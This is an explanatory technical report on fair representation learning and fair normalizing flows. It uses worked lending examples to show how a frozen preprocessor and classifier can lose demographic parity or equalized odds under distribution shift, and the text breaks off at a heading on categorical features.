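# Fair representation learning and distribution shift: why a preprocessor trained with its classifier can fail on new data

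## Fair representations and what a preprocessor depends on

Fair representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that transform data about people before a model uses it to make decisions. A preprocessor, or encoder, converts a person's raw features x (such as income, job history and address) into a set of numbers z, the representation. A downstream classifier h then uses z to predict a label y, such as whether the person will repay a loan. The aim is for z to keep the information that helps predict y and remove information about a binary sensitive attribute a, the group membership, such as sex or race, on which the decision should not depend. Deleting a from the data is not enough, because other features reveal it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings.

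Suppose a lender in Ohio fits a preprocessor to its past applications, trains a classifier on z, checks that the pair approves both groups at nearly the same rate, and starts using it. Later the lender opens branches in New York and runs the same software there with every parameter frozen, or left unchanged. The New York applicants have different incomes, rents and credit histories, so the two groups' approval rates may no longer match. The Ohio applicants are the source distribution, the population that supplied the data for fitting. The New York applicants are the target distribution, and any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift.

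*Retiring Adult* (2021), which built new prediction tasks from US Census Bureau surveys, reports a similar experiment with income in place of loans. The researchers trained a model in one state to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, adjusted its thresholds so that racial groups received positive predictions at equal rates, and tested it in the 49 other states. A model that met the constraint in its own state could miss it in others, by amounts that varied widely. The passage of time had much less effect. Models from 2014, including one that used a fair representation, had almost the same gap between groups on data from each year to 2018. Some changes of population therefore matter far more than others, because of what a preprocessor takes from the data used to fit it.

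### The producer, the consumer and the promise

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) introduced the idea of splitting the work between two parties. Their example was an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, and a credit card company that used the segments to choose which card to show each visitor. They called the network the data owner and the card company the vendor, and they placed the fairness constraint on the owner's mapping so that nobody would need to trust the vendor.

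*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) showed how a computer could learn this from examples. An impartial party publishes the representation z, and any number of vendors may train on it for their own purposes. Later work, including *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021), calls the party that publishes z the data producer and a vendor that trains on it a data consumer. This report uses those terms from here on.

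The method of Zemel and colleagues represents each person by their closeness to a set of K prototypes, which are points in the space of features. A person with features x belongs to prototype k with a probability proportional to exp(−d), where d is the distance from x to the prototype. The K probabilities together are z. Three terms make up the loss:

- a parity term, which adds up, over the prototypes, the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities;
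- a reconstruction term, the squared error in rebuilding x from the prototypes;
- a prediction term, the error in predicting y from a weighted sum of the K probabilities, with one weight w for each prototype.

An optimizer adjusts the prototypes and the weights together. It also learns a separate distance measure for each group. This makes the method attribute-aware, meaning that the producer must know each person's a while the system is in use, whereas an attribute-blind preprocessor needs only x.

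Zemel and colleagues claimed that a consumer could use such a representation in "blackbox fashion" to "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". On Adult, a standard dataset of 45,222 people from the US census with sex as the sensitive attribute, each prototype's average probability differed between women and men by at most 0.0027 on test data. They then used the same representation, fitted with income as the label, to predict age. Compared with a linear model on the raw features, accuracy was less than 7% lower and the difference between the sexes in positive predictions was more than 97% smaller.

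The promise is worded more broadly than the argument behind it, which covers only linear classifiers. If the groups have the same average probability for every prototype, they also have the same average for any weighted sum of those probabilities. But a lender usually approves everyone above a cut-off, and equal averages do not guarantee that equal shares of each group are above it. Suppose there are two prototypes, everyone in group 0 has probabilities (0.5, 0.5), half of group 1 has (1, 0) and the other half has (0, 1). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), but a lender who approves anyone whose first probability exceeds 0.6 approves nobody in group 0 and half of group 1.

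The test data also came from the same census sample as the training data, so these experiments could not show what happens in a new population. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues later proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) that the promise fails once the population changes. They noted that loan applicants differ by institution, branch and date.

### What counts as fair

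Most of this literature measures fairness by comparing groups, using three criteria. We write ŷ for the classifier's decision, with ŷ = 1 for approval.

The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the groups' approval rates, |P(ŷ=1 | a=0) − P(ŷ=1 | a=1)|. Demographic parity holds when the gap is zero.

Equalized odds compares people who have the same true label. In lending, it requires both groups to have the same approval rate among people who would repay (the true positive rate), and the same approval rate among people who would default (the false positive rate). Equal opportunity requires only the first condition. Hardt and colleagues describe it as giving people who pay back their loans an equal opportunity of getting one.

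When base rates differ between groups, a classifier can satisfy one of these criteria and violate another. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Suppose 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 would repay. A classifier that approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group satisfies equalized odds, but it approves 56% of group 0 and 44% of group 1, so its demographic parity gap is 0.12. A perfect classifier, which approves exactly the people who would repay, has a gap of 0.20. Any classifier that achieves parity must make mistakes, and its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference in base rates. Hardt and colleagues also object that parity lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, provided the approval rates match.

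A producer therefore has to decide what information about group membership to hide. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two goals that are easy to confuse. Every classifier on z satisfies demographic parity if z has the same distribution in both groups overall, and equalized odds if z has the same distribution in both groups among people who share a label. When they matched the overall distributions on the Adult dataset, the parity gap fell from 0.40 to 0.04, but the equalized odds gap rose from 0.28 to 0.40. Matching the distributions within each label reduced the equalized odds gap to 0.08 and left a parity gap of 0.17. A preprocessor can thus improve fairness by one criterion and worsen it by another, even when the population stays the same.

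### Statistical distance and its two bounds

A producer who publishes z cannot check every classifier that a consumer might train, and needs one number that covers them all. The statistical distance D does this. Take any yes/no test t on z, and compare how often it gives yes in the two groups:

D = the largest value, over all tests t, of |P(t(z)=1 | a=0) − P(t(z)=1 | a=1)|

D ranges from 0, when the groups' representations are indistinguishable, to 1, when some test separates them completely. When z has finitely many values, D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' probabilities, which is the total variation distance as Dwork and colleagues define it. For example, let z be low, middle or high, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in group 0 and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in group 1. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so D is half their sum, 0.2. The test "is z high?"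 achieves this value.

Two bounds follow, each in a line.

*No classifier's gap exceeds D.* D is the largest demographic parity gap of any yes/no test on z, and a classifier h that takes z as input is such a test.

*No adversary does much better than chance.* If the groups are equally likely, a function g that guesses the group from z has accuracy ½·P(g=1 | a=1) + ½·P(g=0 | a=0) = ½ + ½·[P(g=1 | a=1) − P(g=1 | a=0)], which is at most (1 + D)/2.

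So if D = 0.2, no lender's approval rates for the two groups can differ by more than 20 percentage points, and nobody can guess the group correctly more than 60% of the time. The bound on guessing holds only if the groups are equally likely, because if one group makes up 90% of the population, always guessing that group is right 90% of the time, even when D is zero. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) gives a corresponding bound for equalized odds: the groups' difference in false positive rates plus their difference in false negative rates cannot exceed the sum of two statistical distances, one among people with y = 0 and one among people with y = 1.

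Every probability in these formulas is defined over a particular population. The bounds hold in any population, so no classifier's gap in New York exceeds D if D is the statistical distance in New York. But the producer measured D in Ohio, and the New York value may be different. Parikh and colleagues make the same point about the practical version of this measurement, which is to train a model to recover the group from z. The model's success depends on the evaluation dataset as well as on the model.

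Even within a single population, a producer may underestimate D because it sees only a sample. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting the data. The method uses one part to fit a candidate preprocessor and train an adversary against it. On the other part, it computes a confidence interval for the gap that this adversary achieves. If the upper end of the interval is below a limit chosen by the user, the method releases the preprocessor; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". With a probability the user also chooses, every consumer's gap then stays under the limit. The guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, which the method approximates by training one, and it assumes that future people come from the same distribution as the sample. It therefore covers the Ohio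 lender if its sample of Ohio applicants happens to be unrepresentative, but it does not cover applicants in New York.

### Adversarial training

For a neural network, D is hard to compute directly, since the best test could be any function of z. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, used a second network to search for it. Their system has an encoder, a decoder that rebuilds x from z, a predictor of y, and an adversary that predicts a from z. One loss covers all four:

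α × (reconstruction error) + β × (success of the adversary) + γ × (prediction error)

Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the adversary's parameters slightly to improve its guesses of a. The second updates the parameters of the other three networks to lower the whole loss, which includes making z less useful to the adversary. Over many batches, this pushes the encoder towards representations that predict y but reveal little about a.

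Joint training fits the preprocessor and the classifier together by minimizing one combined loss. Zemel and colleagues used it as early as 2013, with prototypes and weights. Edwards and Storkey extended it to neural networks in an adversarial form, which Balunović and colleagues described in 2021 as perhaps the most prominent approach in the field.

Madras and colleagues tied the adversary to the bounds above by scoring its guesses separately in each group and averaging the scores. They avoided the usual log-loss because it can be a misleading objective for the adversary when one group is much larger. Under their scoring, the best adversary's score is at least the demographic parity gap of any classifier on z. They considered two kinds of consumer, an indifferent vendor who cares about accuracy but not fairness and an adversarial vendor who sets out to discriminate. During training, the classifier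 stands in for the indifferent vendor and the adversary for the adversarial one.

Their evaluation closely follows the producer and consumer arrangement. They trained the whole system, froze the encoder, discarded the other parts, and trained a new classifier on z with no fairness term. One test used health insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with age (split at 70) as the sensitive attribute. They trained the encoder with a measure of mortality risk as the label, then trained new classifiers for ten other tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would file a claim for a given condition. On seven of the ten tasks, their method was the fairest of the five they compared. However, the encoder only partly concealed age. A separate network recovered the age group from their representation 76.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% from a representation learned without a fairness constraint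 and about 74% from always guessing the larger group.

The combined loss in that experiment weights the classifier's error by a coefficient. Madras and colleagues found that setting this coefficient to zero worked better when the representation was used for new tasks, so the encoder that transferred best was not trained jointly with a classifier. They varied the task but used patients from the same dataset throughout, so the result is not evidence about new populations.

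Adversarial training also has a weakness unrelated to shift. D is the largest gap that any test can find, and a trained adversary is only one test, so the gap it finds is a lower bound on D, while the producer needs an upper bound. Balunović and colleagues ran adversarial training 100 times from different random starts on a toy problem for which a perfectly fair and accurate representation exists. The training rarely found a representation that hid the group. Their method, fair normalizing flows, uses invertible encoders so that D can be calculated.

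### Kinds of shift

*Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, sorts shifts by which part of the data changes: the features (covariate shift), the label (label shift), the label given the features (concept shift), the group shares (demographic shift) or the link between label and group (dependence shift). To see how these shifts affect a frozen preprocessor and classifier, it helps to regroup them into four kinds. The pair's demographic parity gap depends only on how features are distributed within each group, and its equalized odds depend only on how features are distributed within each combination of group and label. The table's entries follow from these two facts.

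| Kind of shift | At the lender | Held fixed | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features within a group | One group's applicants have higher incomes than in Ohio | Chance of repayment for given features | Can change | Can change |
| Base rates | A larger share of one group repays | Features of repayers and of defaulters in each group | Can change | Unchanged |
| Relation of label to features | The same income and history now go with a lower chance of repayment | Features within each group | Unchanged | Can change |
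| Group shares | One group makes up more of the applicants | Everything within each group | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Parikh and colleagues prove the result in the row on base rates, which a small example illustrates. Let z be either high or low. In Ohio, 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 repay. The preprocessor gives a high z to 70% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group 0, or 42% + 8% = 50% of the group. In group 1 it gives a high z to 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters, or 32% + 18% = 50% of the group, so D is zero. In New York, 60% of group 1 also repays, and nothing else changes. Now 48% + 12% = 60% of group 1 has a high z, against 50% of group 0, so D is 0.1. The frozen representation now differs between the groups, even though their repayment rates have become equal. If the preprocessor had instead matched the groups among repayers and among defaulters, that match would have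 survived the change in repayment rates.

A change in group proportions doesn't affect either criterion, but it does affect accuracy. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) studies the case in which these proportions change while the distribution within each group stays the same. A model trained on data in which a minority is underrepresented minimizes error for a different mix of people than the target population. Adding a fairness constraint can then appear to raise accuracy on the target, because it happens to compensate for the mismatch.

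Real shifts mix these kinds, and summary figures can fail to show them. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (2021) divides about 1.1 million US mortgage applications from 2018 into eleven Northeastern states and the rest of the country, much like the lender's move from Ohio to New York. Lenders approved 94.1% of White applicants and 85.7% of Black applicants outside the Northeast, and 94.4% and 86.4% in the Northeast. White applicants made up 93.8% of the pool in one region and 92.7% in the other. With approval as the label, base rates and group shares therefore hardly differed between the regions. A lender still could not conclude that a frozen preprocessor would stay fair, because these figures do not describe the applicants' incomes, debts and house prices, which the preprocessor takes as input.

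### What a fitted preprocessor depends on

Three things can leave their mark on a preprocessor while a producer is fitting it, and they are separable.

**The data distribution.** Every method estimates average prototype probabilities, densities, means or an adversary's parameters from the source population. The encoder cancels the differences between groups in that sample. If the differences in the target population are larger, smaller or in other features, the encoder no longer cancels them correctly. *Retiring Adult* gives a rough idea of the size of this effect for the method of Zemel and colleagues. The racial gap in positive predictions was 16.6 percentage points when the method was fitted once nationally and 14.0 when it was fitted separately in each state. Part of the improvement came from using separate classifiers, which reduced the gap from 17.7 to 16.9 points even without a fairness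 method.

**The labels.** A preprocessor depends on the labels if its loss includes a prediction term, or if the producer aims at equalized odds, since matching groups among repayers requires knowing who repaid. A preprocessor can be fit without labels, as in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2019), where the producer does not know what consumers will predict. Their objective keeps as much information about x as possible while limiting the information about a.

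**The classifier.** In joint training, the prediction error reaches the encoder through the classifier. By the chain rule, the gradient of this error with respect to the encoder's parameters is a product of three factors: how the error changes with the prediction, how the prediction changes with the representation z, and how z changes with the parameters. The second factor depends on the classifier being trained, so the encoder learns to represent information in a form that this classifier can use. A different kind of classifier may be less able to use it.

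In the method of Madras and colleagues, the training objective determines whether the encoder depends on the labels and the classifier as well as the data distribution. When the classifier's coefficient is one, the encoder depends on all three. When the coefficient is zero, the encoder depends on the data and the labels if the adversary is for equalized odds, and on the data alone if it is for demographic parity. The encoder depends on the data in every setting, which is a reason to doubt that joint training explains most failures under shift.

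A classifier trained on z also depends on the preprocessor, because it relies on what each coordinate of z means. This is true even if the producer fitted the preprocessor without seeing a classifier. In the method of Zemel and colleagues, each classifier weight belongs to one prototype. Renumbering the prototypes changes neither the parity term nor the reconstruction term, but a consumer who keeps the old weights then applies them to the wrong prototypes.

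A toy problem from Balunović and colleagues illustrates this. Each person has two features, x₁ and x₂. x₂ is almost always positive in group 0 and almost always negative in group 1, while x₁ is positive half the time and negative half the time in both groups. The label is 1 when the two features have the same sign. The encoder leaves group 0 unchanged and flips both signs in group 1. The two groups' representations then have the same distribution, so D is zero, and the rule "approve if z₁ is positive", where z₁ is the first coordinate of the representation, is right for nearly everyone.

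If the producer refits the encoder on new data, the optimizer may find the mirror-image solution, which flips group 0 and leaves group 1 alone. D is still zero, but the consumer's old rule is now wrong for nearly everyone. A third solution, which leaves group 0 alone and flips only x₂ in group 1, is worse for fairness. The representations again coincide and the old rule still approves half of each group, so demographic parity is perfect. But the rule is right for nearly everyone in group 0 and wrong for nearly everyone in group 1. A fairness check based on D or on approval rates would pass all three encoders. A producer who refits the preprocessor for New York must therefore have the consumer refit the classifier too, whether or not the two were trained together.

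## Fair normalizing flows

Balunović and colleagues' method, fair normalizing flows (FNF), fits one invertible encoder per group and adjusts the pair until the two groups' representations overlap. Because the encoders are invertible, the producer can work out how likely any z is in each group, and so can calculate D instead of searching for it with an adversary.

### Invertible networks

A normalizing flow is a neural network in which every z comes from exactly one x, and whose effect on probabilities is easy to compute. An ordinary network can map thousands of different applicants to the same z, so to work out how common that z is in a group, a producer would have to find all of those applicants and add up their probabilities.

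*Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016) describes the building block that FNF uses for continuous features, the affine coupling layer. The layer splits the features into two halves, u and v. It leaves u unchanged and uses it to rescale and move v:

v′ = v × exp(s(u)) + t(u)

Here s and t are ordinary neural networks. The layer is easy to invert because u is still available, so we can compute s(u) and t(u) again, subtract t(u) from v′ and divide by exp(s(u)). For example, if an applicant has v = 2, and their u gives exp(s(u)) = 3 and t(u) = −1, then v′ = 3 × 2 − 1 = 5, and inverting the layer gives (5 + 1)/3 = 2. This never requires inverting s or t, so they can be as complicated as the designer likes.

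One layer changes only half of the features, so a flow stacks several layers and alternates which half stays the same. A neural network computes the scale and the move from u because a stack of purely linear layers would collapse into a single linear layer, which can only turn one normal distribution into another (*Generative Models*, 2026).

The density of a group at a point describes how concentrated its members are there. If f is the flow, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of z from the density of x:

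p_Z(z) = p_X(f⁻¹(z)) × |det J|

J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f⁻¹ at z, and the absolute value of its determinant measures how much f⁻¹ enlarges or shrinks a small region around z. With a single feature and f(x) = 2x, the flow spreads the same people over twice the range, so the density halves. The determinant of a large matrix is usually slow to compute, but the matrix for a coupling layer is triangular, so its determinant is a product of scale factors. In the example above, the layer stretches v by a factor of 3, so the density at the applicant's z is a third of the density at their x.

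The formula converts densities but does not supply the first one. A producer still has to estimate how x is distributed in each group.

### Why each group needs its own flow

A single invertible network for everybody cannot hide the group at all, although it would be simpler and the producer would not need to know anyone's group. Someone who has only z can run the network backwards to recover x and then apply the test on x that best separates the two groups, so D is the same after encoding as before.

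The change-of-variables formula leads to the same conclusion. At every point, a shared flow multiplies both groups' densities by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves this invariance for all f-divergences, which are measures that depend on the ratio of two densities. *Transport f divergences* (2025) lists total variation as an f-divergence.

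In *Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022) fitted one flow to everybody and another to a chosen "pivot" group. They sent each person's data forwards through the first flow and backwards through the second, which translates it into the pivot group's feature space without using a. They acknowledge that an invertible map cannot remove information about the group, but argue that theirs obscures the difference in practice. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, classifiers recovered race less well from the translated data than from the original. But by the invariance result, the best possible adversary does exactly as well on both, so the drop reflects the limits of the classifiers they tried. A determined consumer could undo the translation.

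So an encoder that hides the group must either give different people the same z or treat the groups differently. FNF is attribute-aware: it uses a flow f₀ for group 0 and a flow f₁ for group 1. The lender's New York branch would therefore have to record each applicant's a, and an error in that record would send the applicant through the wrong flow.

The two flows together discard no information about a person, so anyone who knows both z and a can recover x exactly. A consumer who sees only z cannot tell whether it describes a person from one group or a different person from the other. Both the fairness and the loss of accuracy come from this uncertainty.

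### Fitting the two flows

The producer first estimates the densities p₀ and p₁ of the features in the two groups, using any model that returns a density. These estimates stay fixed while the producer trains the flows, and the change-of-variables formula turns them into densities p_Z0 and p_Z1 of the representation.

These two densities determine the best possible adversary, which guesses group 1 wherever p_Z1(z) is at least p_Z0(z) and group 0 elsewhere. No other rule does better when the two groups count equally, because this one always guesses the group that is more likely at z. The adversary's accuracy is (1 + D)/2, so the producer can measure D by encoding a sample from each group and taking the difference in how often the adversary guesses group 1. With 10,000 people per group, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that the true D is at most about 0.03 above the measured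 value.

D is a poor objective for training, however. It depends on counting yes/no answers, and a small change in a flow's parameters usually leaves the count as it was, so there is no gradient to follow. Balunović and colleagues minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which changes smoothly. For group 0, it is the average over that group's members of

log p_Z0(z) − log p_Z1(z)

and the producer estimates it from a batch of people. Call this average L₀. It is large when members of group 0 have representations that are rare in group 1, but it may miss representations that are common in group 1 and rare in group 0. The loss therefore also includes L₁, the same average with the groups exchanged. The sum L₀ + L₁ is the symmetrized KL divergence, and it limits D through Pinsker's inequality: D² is at most (L₀ + L₁)/4. If training reduces the sum to 0.04, D is at most 0.1.

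L₀ is computed by encoding a member of group 0 with f₀ and then applying the inverse of f₁ to the result. This gives the group 1 features that f₁ would map to the same z. The two encoders thus pair every person in one group with a counterpart in the other, and training adjusts the pairing until counterparts are equally common in their respective groups.

Many pairings achieve this, and most of them would be useless for prediction. A pairing might match reliable payers in one group with likely defaulters in the other. The full loss therefore includes the error L_clf of a classifier h that predicts y from z:

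L = γ(L₀ + L₁) + (1 − γ)L_clf

The weight γ is between 0 and 1. Each training step draws a batch from each group, encodes it, computes L and updates the parameters of f₀, f₁ and h together. The gradient that reaches f₀ is γ times the gradient of L₀ + L₁ plus (1 − γ) times the gradient of the prediction error. The first term depends only on the two flows and the estimated densities. The second depends on the labels and, because it passes through h, on the current classifier.

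When γ = 1, the second part of the loss vanishes. The flows then depend only on the feature distributions of the two groups, and h is not trained, so a consumer has to fit a classifier afterwards. *AdapFair* (Huang, Tang and Chang, 2024) describes FNF as requiring joint optimization with a classifier. Joint optimization is in fact optional, but the choice is important because, without labels, nothing in the loss favours a pairing that is useful for prediction.

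### Results on Adult and Health

In experiments reported in 2021–22, Balunović and colleagues compared FNF with adversarial methods on Adult by training a kind of adversary that those methods had not trained against. The adversary's accuracy is averaged over the two groups, so guessing gives 50%. It reached 84.58% on representations from LAFTR, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, and 59.56% on representations from FNF. For FNF, Balunović and colleagues could also calculate that no adversary would exceed 61.12%.

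The best accuracy is (1 + D)/2, so these figures imply that D is at most 0.22 with FNF and at least 0.69 with LAFTR. No consumer's approval rates for women and men could therefore differ by more than 22 percentage points with FNF, whereas a consumer who set out to discriminate could produce a gap of at least 69 points with LAFTR. The trained adversary came within two points of the calculated limit for FNF, which suggests that the limit is not overly loose.

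The second dataset was Health, the insurance records that Madras and colleagues had used. FNF reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08, and accuracy fell by 3.9%.

Balunović and colleagues also tested whether a representation of these patients would be useful for predicting labels that the producer had not seen, each for a group of medical conditions. FNF reduced the statistical distance from 0.99 to 0.31. A classifier for METAB3, a group of metabolic conditions, was 73.1% accurate on the new representation, compared with 75.4% on the original. The patients came from the same population as before, so the test did not measure the effect of a shift in who the patients are. Other researchers later tested frozen flows on new populations.

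Later tests on new labels gave more mixed results. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) fitted FNF to Health with many settings. For each new label, they recorded the best accuracy among the classifiers with a parity gap of at most 0.20. For comparison, *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer for four of these labels, along with the accuracy and gap of a classifier trained with no fairness method. The table combines the two sources.

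| New label | Always guessing the common answer | FNF, gap at most 0.20 | No fairness method | Gap with no fairness method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METAB3 | 65.1% | 75.0% | 78.4% | 0.39 |
| MSC2a3 | 61.9% | 73.0% | 78.4% | 0.20 |
| NEUMENT | 71.4% | 71.9% | 81.4% | 0.24 |
| ARTHSPIN | 67.9% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 0.17 |

FNF kept most of the accuracy on two labels, including METAB3, the label in the original test. On the last two labels, a classifier using FNF was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. ARTHSPIN is the worst case for FNF, because the classifier with no fairness method was about ten points more accurate and already had a gap below 0.20.

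The pairing of people probably explains these results. A consumer must give both members of a pair the same prediction. If the producer paired people who share one label, they may still differ on another, and any classifier the consumer uses will then be wrong about one of them.

Pouget and colleagues retested five methods, including FNF, and found a related problem with fairness. On Health, some of the supposedly fair representations gave larger gaps on new labels than the raw features did. This is consistent with the guarantee. A statistical distance of 0.31 limits every consumer's gap to 0.31, and an ordinary classifier for MSC2a3 has a gap of 0.20, so the gap can grow without exceeding the limit.

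### A bound on the effect of a shift

The guarantee on D assumes that the producer knows p₀ and p₁, but the producer has only estimates. Theorem 5.5 of Balunović and colleagues shows that if each group's estimate is within ε/2 of the true density in total variation, then the true D exceeds the D computed from the estimates by at most ε.

Nothing in the proof requires the two densities to be an estimate and the truth. They can equally be a source and a target. Let δ₀ be the total variation distance between group 0's features in Ohio and in New York, and let δ₁ be the same for group 1. For frozen encoders,

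D in New York ≤ D in Ohio + δ₀ + δ₁

The proof uses the triangle inequality for total variation. The distance between the two groups in New York is at most the sum of three distances: from group 0 in New York to group 0 in Ohio, from group 0 in Ohio to group 1 in Ohio, and from group 1 in Ohio to group 1 in New York. The second distance is D in Ohio. The first and third each compare one group with itself in two places, and both places use the same flow for that group, so by the invariance result these distances equal δ₀ and δ₁.

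All of these distances include a factor of one half, as D does. *Universal approximation property of invertible neural networks* (2022) uses the same convention. Balunović and colleagues omit it in their proof, so their total variation is twice as large for the same pair of distributions.

The bound contains no classifier, labels or γ, so two pairs of flows with the same D in Ohio have the same bound in New York, even if the producer trained one pair jointly with a classifier and the other without. The bound also does not depend on invertibility. An encoder that maps different people to the same representation cannot move two distributions further apart, so the inequality also holds for prototypes or for an adversarially trained network.

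The bound can be applied to the earlier example with a high or low z, where the share of group 1 that repays rose from 40% to 60%. For this change in base rates, δ₁ is 0.2 times the distance between the features of the group's repayers and those of its defaulters. That distance is at most 1, so D rises by at most 0.2. In this example, the same calculation on the representation gives the exact increase. Repayers and defaulters in group 1 were 0.5 apart, and D rose by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

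The bound quickly becomes useless as the number of features grows. For example, suppose there are 16 independent, normally distributed features, and each feature's mean moves by half a standard deviation in both groups. Each group's shift is then 0.68, and the bound exceeds 1, the largest value D can have.

The bound is also hard to evaluate, since it requires the densities of both groups in the new population. Jovanović and colleagues, two of whom also developed FNF, make a similar objection to the original guarantee, because estimating densities with a known margin of error requires restrictive assumptions, such as a limit on how quickly the density can change from one point to the next. Their method, FARE, uses a decision tree to assign each person to one of a limited number of cells, so the producer can bound D by counting the people in each cell. For one representation of the Health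 data, this gave an upper limit of 0.391 on any consumer's gap. They then trained 24 classifiers on the representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the limit. Counting removes the assumptions about densities, but the limit still applies only to the population the sample came from.

A lender that has a sample of New York applicants and their group membership can encode the applicants and estimate D directly, which is better than relying on the bound.

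### A worked example

Suppose x is a credit score in standardized units. In Ohio, it is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, and its mean is 0 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. On the raw scores, D is 0.683. The producer chooses f₀(x) = x and f₁(x) = x − 2, which gives both groups a mean of 0 and makes D zero. The consumer approves anyone with z > 0, which is half of each group.

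The table shows what happens in New York under several shifts. In the first four rows, the encoders and the classifier are frozen.

| Mean scores in New York | Encoders | D | Bound on D | Approved, group 0 | Approved, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 (as in Ohio) | x and x − 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 and 3 | x and x − 2 | 0.383 | 0.383 | 50% | 84% |
| 1 and 3 | x and x − 2 | 0 | 0.766 | 84% | 84% |
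| −1 and 3 | x and x − 2 | 0.683 | 0.766 | 16% | 84% |
| 0 and 3 | Refit: x and x − 3 | 0 | – | 50% | 50% |
| 0 and 3 | Refit: −x and −(x − 3) | 0 | – | 50% | 50% |

When only group 1's mean rises, to 3, the frozen encoder subtracts too little and leaves the group's representation centred on 1. D becomes 0.383, which equals the bound. The consumer's parity gap is slightly smaller, at 0.341, because the consumer's cut-off is 0 and the cut-off that best separates the groups is 0.5.

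If both means rise by 1, the bound doubles to 0.766, but D stays at zero because the two groups have moved together and the encoders still cancel the difference between them. If the means instead move apart by 1 each, the bound is again 0.766, but D reaches 0.683. The bound adds the sizes of the two shifts regardless of direction, so it can be the same for a harmless change and a serious one.

The shift that leaves D at zero still raises the lender's approval rate from 50% to 84%, a change that a monitor tracking only the parity gap would miss. Whether the extra approvals are a mistake depends on the labels. If a given score means the same chance of repayment in New York as in Ohio, the new applicants are better risks. If New York scores are inflated, the lender is approving people it would have refused in Ohio.

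### Reversed coordinates

Refitting the encoders fixes the case where only group 1's mean rises. With the encoders x and x − 3, both representations are again centred on 0, D is zero and the consumer's old rule approves half of each group. The encoders −x and −(x − 3) do equally well on every measure in the table, but with them the old rule approves the opposite half of each group, as with the mirror-image encoder in the earlier toy problem. An applicant from group 1 with a score of 4 has z = 1 under the first pair and z = −1 under the second.

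The invariance result explains why this can happen. Applying the same invertible map to both groups leaves D unchanged, which rules out using one shared flow. For the same reason, once a producer has found two flows that match the groups, applying any further invertible map to both outputs gives another pair with the same D and the same KL loss. That map could reverse the sign of z, add 5 to it or exchange two of its coordinates, so the fairness loss does not determine what the coordinates mean. If the map adds 5, the consumer's frozen rule approves almost everyone.

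A consumer may have no warning of a reversal. Under both refitted pairs, z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each group, so monitoring the distribution of z would reveal no change. To notice the reversal, the consumer needs either labels from New York, which for loans may take years to arrive, or a few reference applicants whose z it can compare before and after the refit.

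Real flows can produce such reversals. A single affine coupling layer cannot reverse a coordinate, because it multiplies by a positive number, but several layers together can. If one layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first, the next adds the new first coordinate to the second, and a third repeats the subtraction, the plane turns by 90 degrees. Six such layers turn it by 180 degrees, which reverses both coordinates. An optimizer that starts from the old parameters may be less likely to reach a reversed solution, but the fairness loss does not favor the original solution over a reversed one.

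Adding the classifier's error to the loss leaves the coordinates just as arbitrary if the optimizer also refits the classifier. The encoders −x and −(x − 3) with the rule "approve if z < 0" make the same decisions as x and x − 3 with the rule "approve if z > 0", so the two solutions have the same loss. The error term prevents a reversal only when the optimizer holds the consumer's existing classifier fixed and fits the encoders to it, using labels from the new population.

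As in the toy problem, a refit can also reverse the decisions for only one group. The encoders x and −(x − 3) do this by changing the pairing, so that the strongest applicants in one group are paired with the weakest in the other. In *Fairness Through Matching*, Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that every model with perfect demographic parity, whether or not it uses flows, implies a transport map, a rule that matches members of one group with members of the other so that matched people receive the same prediction. Some of these maps are clearly undesirable, and measures of group fairness cannot distinguish them from the others.

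Kim and colleagues propose that the designer choose the map. One option is the optimal transport map, which makes matched people as similar as possible on average. In the example, matching x in group 1 with x − 3 in group 0 gives an average squared difference of 9 between their scores, while the reversed matching gives 13, so optimal transport selects the sensible matching. In their experiments, this map improved fairness within subsets of the population. A second option, which also uses the label to measure similarity, gave better predictions and came closer to equalized odds.

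Choosing the map between the groups would prevent a reversal of one group but not a reversal of both together. The encoders −x and −(x − 3) match the same people as x and x − 3, and differ only in the direction of the scale. A refit that has to work with a frozen classifier therefore needs to fix both the matching and the direction.

### Categorical features

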